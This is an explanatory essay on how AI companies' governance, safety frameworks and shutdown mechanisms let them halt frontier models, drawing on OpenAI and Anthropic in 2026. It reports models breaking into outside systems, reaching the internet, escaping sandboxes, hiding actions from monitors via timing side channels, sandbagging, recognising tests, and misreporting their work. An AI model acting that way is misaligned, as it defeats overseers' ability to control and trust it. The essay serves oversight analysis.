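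OpenAI's directors are under stricter conditions than this, because OpenAI began as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the conversion. Both agreed not to object in return for promises about control. Stokel-Walker describes two of the terms in OpenAI's memorandum with California: the foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The statement that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued at the same time gives further conditions:

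- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' returns out of account.
- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

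The first of these considerably changes the balancing that the law requires. If directors obey it, they cannot defend the release of a dangerous model by saying that a delay would have cost too much. A state official can also rely on a signed agreement that shareholders cannot repeal by vote. In 2023 the nonprofit had no such outside backing for a decision to stop.

The committee can also act in a smaller dispute than the one in 2023. It can withhold one model without dismissing anyone, so it need not provoke the whole staff. But its power covers only releases, so OpenAI can keep using a withheld model internally.

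Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants. She added that with overlapping boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has a financial interest, since a long stop would reduce the value of its 26% stake. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

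Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. To stop a release, Kolter's committee would have to learn of a danger, disagree with Altman and then use a power that could cost the company billions of dollars. The committee has the right to do so, but the staff and suppliers who defeated the board in 2023 could still abandon the company.

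### Anthropic's trust and its founders

In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* publicly introduced the trust of that name, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the right to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 added a second centre of control. The company's seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, now hold a majority of the ordinary votes.

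Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, divides the stock into five classes:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, 49.9% in all | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
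| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The 50.1% applies to general shareholder votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' Class A holdings are roughly 10% of the company, based on the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and the size of one block of Class N shares given in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their votes, so Anthropic has almost completely separated control from profit.

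Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

The trust currently chooses four of the board's seven directors. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus denies it any authority over daily management or strategy. To withhold a model against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors or replace them. Those directors would then have to outvote the other three and order management to withhold the model. This process could stop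 a release planned for next month, but it would be far too slow for a system already causing harm.

It is also unclear whether a disputed release would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such a question. The board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee. Stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

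The trustees' judgement matters a great deal because few rules constrain it. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Four of the five seats are filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Ben Bernanke led America's central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, so he knows something about rare disasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI research, so they will depend on others to interpret a worrying test result.

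### Who can overrule the trust

Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of its investors could overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described the arrangement as a "kill switch" that let investors dismiss trustees who cost them too much. The arrangement may explain why Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, could tell anxious investors during OpenAI's crisis that the same thing could not happen to Anthropic.

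Critics wanted to know what vote was needed to change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The same critic later obtained the company's founding document from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the only new information of moderate importance was the voting thresholds for changing the trust, and that the main concerns remained. The critic read the document to mean that the company could not disempower the trust while the trust's special stock existed, and that only the trust could give up that stock, though he thought this reading seemed "crazy".

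The 2026 prospectus seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from outside investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to override the trustees. His reading is plausible because Anthropic gives employees a class of stock with votes on certain limited matters, and Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

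If it is correct, Anthropic has turned part of what happened at OpenAI into a formal procedure. The employees and their leaders could overrule the guardians by vote, without threatening to resign. That would be safer in one respect, because a dispute would not have to put the whole company at risk. But the employees own equity, and they might vote against a costly stop for the same reasons that moved OpenAI's staff. The founders would also have to agree, which protects the trust for as long as most of them want it to work.

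Once the founders leave and their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the elected directors at once. If the trust's stock passed to someone who did not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

Share classes do not limit the power of those who can withhold computing or money. Amazon's and Google's Class N stock carries no ordinary votes, but both companies supply Anthropic with computing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. With that much cash, it could survive a short stop without asking investors for help. A long stop would be much harder, because the computing bills would continue without revenue from new models. A trustee who wanted to pause development for two years would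 have to explain how Anthropic would pay those bills.

### Founders who answer to nobody

At several of Anthropic's competitors, the founders control the company without sharing power with a trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held just over half between them at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's IPO concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

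A founder with a majority of the votes can order a stop quickly, and no shareholder can remove him for it. This meets the requirement for power if the founder wants to stop, but nobody else can make him stop if he doesn't. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. A founder may also depend on staff he can't replace, but he has chosen the managers and usually has their loyalty, as Altman did.

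Investors have been willing to buy shares that carry so little influence. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But those investors were trusting founders to make money, whereas a mission guardian may deliberately give up some profit.

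### Guardians who do too little

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to give in. Tallarita argued just after OpenAI's crisis that "[e]ven creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much outside funding. He also expects talented people and capital to move to companies that restrain them less. In 2023, OpenAI's staff only threatened to move, but that was enough to make the board give in.

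*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that a slide from social purpose towards profit may be inevitable. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, employees paid in stock are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the mission. Directors who know that a strict decision might set off a revolt can make milder decisions instead, so the drift can happen without a dramatic confrontation. The guardians may keep all their formal powers but never use them.

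This argument explains OpenAI's crisis well, but it does not show that guardians make no difference. The conditions of 2025 gave OpenAI's nonprofit more specific authority over safety than it had before, even though investors would presumably have preferred less. Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This warning protects Anthropic from lawsuits and also makes it harder for investors to claim later that a stop betrayed them. Not all talented people want less constrained employers, either. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic because he wanted more attention to safety.

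### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too weak, but they worry more that guardians may be too powerful. A company can pay managers for higher profits, but nobody has found a good way to pay someone for benefiting humanity. Nor can anyone replace guardians who do the job badly. Guardians may therefore both harm investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They say that the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the only company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that has given such guardians power over investors whose interests were sharply at odds with the mission.

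When Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board whose independent directors would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

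In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and her colleagues announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, others boycotted its products, and an activist investor intervened. The dispute led to several lawsuits, including three between Unilever and the independent directors. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

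The directors did not get what they wanted. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company so that the directors could not cause it such trouble again.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's crisis as a second case of double trouble, because the directors endangered the investors and then lost control themselves. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do much good, because competitors without them would take the opportunities those companies gave up.

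The evidence is thin, because it comes from only three companies, one of which had not failed, and Ben & Jerry's guardians worked fairly well for twenty years. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Israeli licence had nothing to do with tail risk. The more useful lesson from Ben & Jerry's may be about how power was divided. Its directors controlled the mission and Unilever controlled the business, so Unilever could find a way around the directors. At an AI company, the managers likewise control the computers, the staff and most of the information, whatever rights the guardians hold.

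What counts as stopping a company too often also changes when the possible harm is enormous. If a company is worth $100 billion and its system might do $10 trillion of harm, closing it for good would cost investors $100 billion, which is justified if the chance of the harm is above 1%. Guardians who closed companies like this on warnings of 2% would be acting correctly, but in 98 cases out of 100 the harm would not have happened anyway. Almost every closure would therefore look like a mistake afterwards, and investors would be furious.

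The calculation assumes that nobody else will build the system. If there is a 90% chance that a competitor will build it and run the same risk, closing the company removes only a tenth of the danger, and the chance of harm would have to be above 10% to justify the closure. Fried and Reiter are right that guardians at a single company may accomplish little, especially when competitors can easily take over its work.

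### Making an override visible

Guardians who can be defeated may still be worth having if defeating them is difficult and public. When a warning at Boeing never reached the directors, nobody outside the company knew that anyone had ignored it. At OpenAI, the people who wanted Altman back had to threaten the board publicly. Employees, customers and regulators learned in a weekend how much authority the nonprofit actually had, and Anthropic's clients immediately began asking its lawyer whether the same could happen at Anthropic.

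Anthropic's stock-market listing makes some outcomes of a safety dispute harder to hide. A listed American company generally has four business days to report the departure of a director, a change to its founding document or the result of a shareholder vote. If the trust replaced a director over a safety dispute, or the founders and employees voted to weaken the trust, the public would hear of it within about a week. But no rule requires the company to report a meeting at which the trustees discussed a dangerous model and left the decision to management, so the public would not hear of that.

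## The rules companies write for when to stop

Guardians and managers have less to fight over if the company has already agreed on what would make it stop. Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, which specifies the safeguards required for each dangerous capability and when the company will stop. A company can easily write strict rules before it has a dangerous model, but following them is harder when a model is nearly ready to sell and competitors are close behind.

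### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

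A test result leads to a decision in several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests before a release. A score above a preset level suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the results. It can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model.
3. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards reduce the risk enough, and makes a recommendation.
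4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

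The chief executive or his designate also appoints the advisory group and can decide without it, so the group can inform him but has little power to restrain him. The committee can restrain him more effectively, using the legal powers it gained in 2025, if it learns of a problem in time. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for management to hide an alarming result from its researchers.

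Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns automated research. A model would cross the last if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI similarly measures whether a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Measuring such an acceleration reveals the danger only after it has begun, so OpenAI also watches for an AI system with superhuman research ability.

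Anthropic no longer ties each threshold to a fixed list of safeguards. It publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Under its 2025 rules, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decisions. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. The reviewers can interpret a worrying result for trustees without a background in AI, but a review cannot stop a release.

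In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies share, but the details differ. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework added warning levels below its thresholds so that staff would look more closely before a model became dangerous. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe, which it might not do if competitors' models were just as capable. xAI set numerical limits, one of which required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. That limit is easy to check but has little to do with the risk of a rare catastrophe.

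### How much a clean record proves

The companies have good reason to test what a model can do before they test how it behaves. A model that cannot design a virus will not help anyone design one, however many people ask, and staff may be able to confirm that it lacks the ability with a modest number of tests. Once a model has the ability, the company has to show that its safeguards almost never fail, which takes far more evidence.

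Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time someone attacks it, and it has withstood n independent attacks. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A statistician who wants 95% confidence will rule out every p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, this gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So a thousand clean trials leave open a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, at which 3,000 of a million attacks would succeed. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one of the trials fails, it takes about 4.7 million.

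The trials also have to be independent and resemble real attacks. A thousand rewordings of one attack are closer to one trial than to a thousand, and the attack that eventually succeeds may be one that nobody thought of. This kind of testing is impractical for the catastrophe itself, because the company in the earlier example would need 30,000 machine-years without a disaster to show that its $1 billion measure had cut the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000.

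Using several safeguards at once can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a monitor misses one attack in 1,000, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) also fails once in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million, and a few thousand trials of each would be enough to measure their failure rates. But a model capable of escaping the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor, in which case both could fail together nearly once in 1,000.

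Even the tests of ability can mislead, because someone may later get more out of a model with better instructions or tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI says it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. That is a sensible response to weak evidence when a mistake would only add an unnecessary safeguard, but it is harder to sustain when a mistake would halt development needlessly.

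If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in tests is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then the company can learn from only 30,000 of three million clean trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the target. If the model recognises every test, more testing of the same kind does not help.

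OpenAI's 2025 framework treats sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, as a subject for research. OpenAI says that if it cannot get around the problem, it should assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was advising developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work. Anthropic says AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, so a deceptive model could corrupt the evidence about itself.

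### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic would have to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic later said that this commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same.

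Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would keep the parts that had worked, improve those that hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

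Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The same reasoning applied in the earlier calculation, where closing a company removed only a tenth of the danger because a competitor would probably build the system anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

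Critics replied that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on competitors, it could have said so originally. They had read the old policy as unconditional and clear about when Anthropic would pause. They are right about the old policy, since Anthropic now calls the new approach a change. But Anthropic's argument is about what a single company should do from now on, and its earlier promise doesn't refute that argument.

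A stronger reply is that the promise was most useful in the situation Anthropic describes. Any company can pause when its competitors are far behind or equally careful. A company binds itself in advance because it expects to be tempted later, and pressure from competitors is the most likely temptation. Every developer, including the ones Anthropic is worried about, can also argue that a competitor would do the same thing anyway.

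Anthropic has replaced much of its old commitment with public reporting. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises to grade itself publicly on them, but says the goals "are not hard commitments". It also aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports. If these reports are candid, outsiders may learn more from them than from the old commitment, but they can't make the company stop if they find the risk unacceptable.

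### When a competitor is less careful

Anthropic has also promised to follow the stricter recommendations in situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI's arrangement runs in the opposite direction. It starts with stricter requirements and allows itself to relax them if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. (Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception in a footnote.)

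Before relaxing its rules in response to a competitor, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stricter. These conditions are better than a general exception for competition because OpenAI could not weaken its rules quietly. But OpenAI would still judge both the competitor's safeguards and its own.

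The condition about overall risk works differently for misuse and for accidents. If one company's model already gives anyone who asks a workable plan for a biological weapon, a second model that does the same may add little danger. But if the danger is that a system escapes its operators' control, each new system adds its own chance of escape. If five companies each run a system with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the total is nearly 5 in 1,000. A sixth such system would add almost another 1 in 1,000, so its company cannot justify running it by pointing to the other five.

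### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work voluntarily in 2026. The stops differed considerably in size and cause.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests that could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity | Until the work met the rules |
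| OpenAI, August | Some late-stage training, and its largest planned training run | The same tests, and a break-in by another OpenAI model | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training that reached the internet | 11 days |
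| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of its behaviour | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, reported in December | Start of training for new advanced models | No incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks |

OpenAI's August stops came closest to following a written threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, was so good at coding and hacking that the company could not rule out the Critical level. But in July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described its new precautions as part of a wider tightening of standards, not only a response to the break-in. The threshold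 and the break-in probably both mattered, and it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have stopped without the break-in.

A strict reading of the framework could have required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra once it treated the model as possibly Critical. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security rules. It could argue that those rules were the Critical standard the framework required, but it was still writing that standard and a new version of the framework. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their work until they met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

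The largest training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later began releasing it, with limits on who could use its full hacking abilities. The threshold therefore led to a delay and tighter security, but OpenAI itself decided when both were sufficient.

The September pause followed an accident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It used that access to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.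 It had also recently emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. They had found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences, then repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, without live internet access. No threshold in the 2025 framework called for this pause. The framework treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research and sets no level at which OpenAI must stop. OpenAI's managers had to use their own judgement, and they acted much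 faster than Boeing's did after its first crash.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, not an accident. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

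Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, because a model that misleads its users is a poor product, and the previous version was less than a month old. OpenAI also hoped to train future models from the same base, so it did not lose all of its work. The faults were common enough to show up in testing, but testing could easily have missed a fault that appeared once in a million tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for withholding the model, but the decision is little evidence of whether it would withhold one that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to people who didn't use it.

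Altman's defence of the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that the board's committee did not have to overrule him. So the committee's power to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes remains untested, at least in public.

Anthropic also stopped some work after its models broke into real systems during evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Later it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. It said it had decided on this delay independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying the news site TechCrunch.

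In accepting a six-week delay, Anthropic acted more cautiously than it had promised to. By Mowshowitz's reading of its October prospectus, the company will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to its competitors unless its AI learns to improve itself. A company may be willing to stop briefly but refuse to promise to do so, because a promise could bind it to a much longer stop later.

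All of these stops were short. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it gave this as a reason for common standards among developers. OpenAI presumably kept earning money from models already on sale, and 11 days is 3% of a year. Its staff did not revolt as they had in 2023, though they might react differently to a year-long pause.

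Most of the pauses in training came after a model had already done something alarming. Stopping then is far better than carrying on, and it can prevent a second, larger accident. But it does not protect against a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents first, which is the case a written threshold should cover.

### Asking for a safety case first

OpenAI has since tried to require more evidence before work begins. It uses safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long relied on similar arguments. In September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complications.

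*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job that used a model as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use by employees, and another before it is released to outside customers. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

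These stage reviews favour delay when the evidence is unclear, because a model stays where it is until someone makes a convincing case for moving it. A simple threshold rule lets a model go ahead unless a test shows that it is dangerous, so a weak test favours release. The reviews also cover internal use, which a rule about releases alone would miss.

OpenAI still decides which safety cases are convincing. It says that the advisory group "may" review these decisions and that the committee oversees them, which leaves management considerable discretion. Any safety case also depends on the probability of rare failures. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so its argument is strong only if the layers do not fail together.

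OpenAI's tests during the September pause gave mixed evidence on this. Agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that in one experiment, agents passed information between supposedly isolated environments by exploiting small differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

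In October METR and the research group Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

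## How a running system is halted, and how halts fail

A monitor can alert a company to a problem, but someone still has to halt the system. Shutting down a running system takes six steps. Someone notices the danger and decides to act, the order reaches the system, the system halts, someone confirms that it has halted, and later someone decides that it may restart.

Deciding whether to halt a system can take much longer than noticing the problem. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet in September 2026, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within about a quarter of an hour. The run then continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand, according to the technology news site CIOL. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it didn't, staff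 were unsure whether it was supposed to.

### Four questions about a stop button

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button is only part of what stops a machine. He asks four questions about any system for halting one: what people can halt and whether halting it would do harm, who may halt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Engineers answer the first question, but the other three must be settled by laws and company rules.

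Deciding to stop an escalator is easy because anyone can see that a rider is trapped, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is usually safe.

A chemical plant is hard to halt safely because it contains heat, pressure and reacting material that an abrupt halt can release. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a fixed order, with automatic valves, relief valves and physical containment as backup if the operators fail. On a railway, the difficulty is coordination. A passenger may be the first to see smoke, but the driver has to choose where to stop the train, and controllers have to manage the trains behind it.

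An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision by using software tools, combines these difficulties. It may also work against the halt, which no escalator does. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

- the model itself
- the connections to its tools
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips
- the electricity supply

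Each way of halting a running system has a weakness. If the company stops the model from producing more output, other machines may still carry out commands the model has already issued. If a customer cuts off the model's access to one tool, it may try another. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need. None of these methods recalls an email the model has already sent or reverses a payment it has made.

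Different companies often control different parts of a running AI system. The owner of a chemical plant can lock the gate. But a company that sells access to a model may control only the model and its servers, while a customer controls the program and the tools. A company that runs agents in its own laboratory, as OpenAI does, controls much more of the system.

Perez describes six situations in which a halt fails.

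| Situation | Why the halt fails |
|---|---|
| A financial agent sells investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations | The harm is complete before anyone can decide |
| A connected oven overheats while only a child is at home | The person who notices has no permission to halt it |
| An agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants | Halting the agent does not bring the water back for days |
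| A system gets around a safeguard on another model's dangerous abilities | Proof may be scarce, and the system may resist |
| An assistant drifts from its task one sensible step at a time | No single step seems to justify a halt |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The pilot could abandon the landing but does not |

Most of these failures are hypothetical, but the one involving pilots is documented. Airlines expect pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites Flight Safety Foundation research in which they did so only about 3% of the time. In a more encouraging experiment he cites on drift, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened.

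### Authority that nobody used

In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but reminding people that they may act takes little effort.

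Professionals also leave such authority unused. In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico for BP, which had hired the rig from its owner, Transocean. Both companies told every worker that they could stop unsafe work. On the evening of 20 April, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it. After they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising. The crew and BP's supervisors persuaded themselves that the cause was harmless, got a better reading from a different pipe, and went ahead.

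The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8.52 pm. The crew did not respond until about 9.40, when drilling mud was spilling onto the rig. The first explosion came nine minutes later. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

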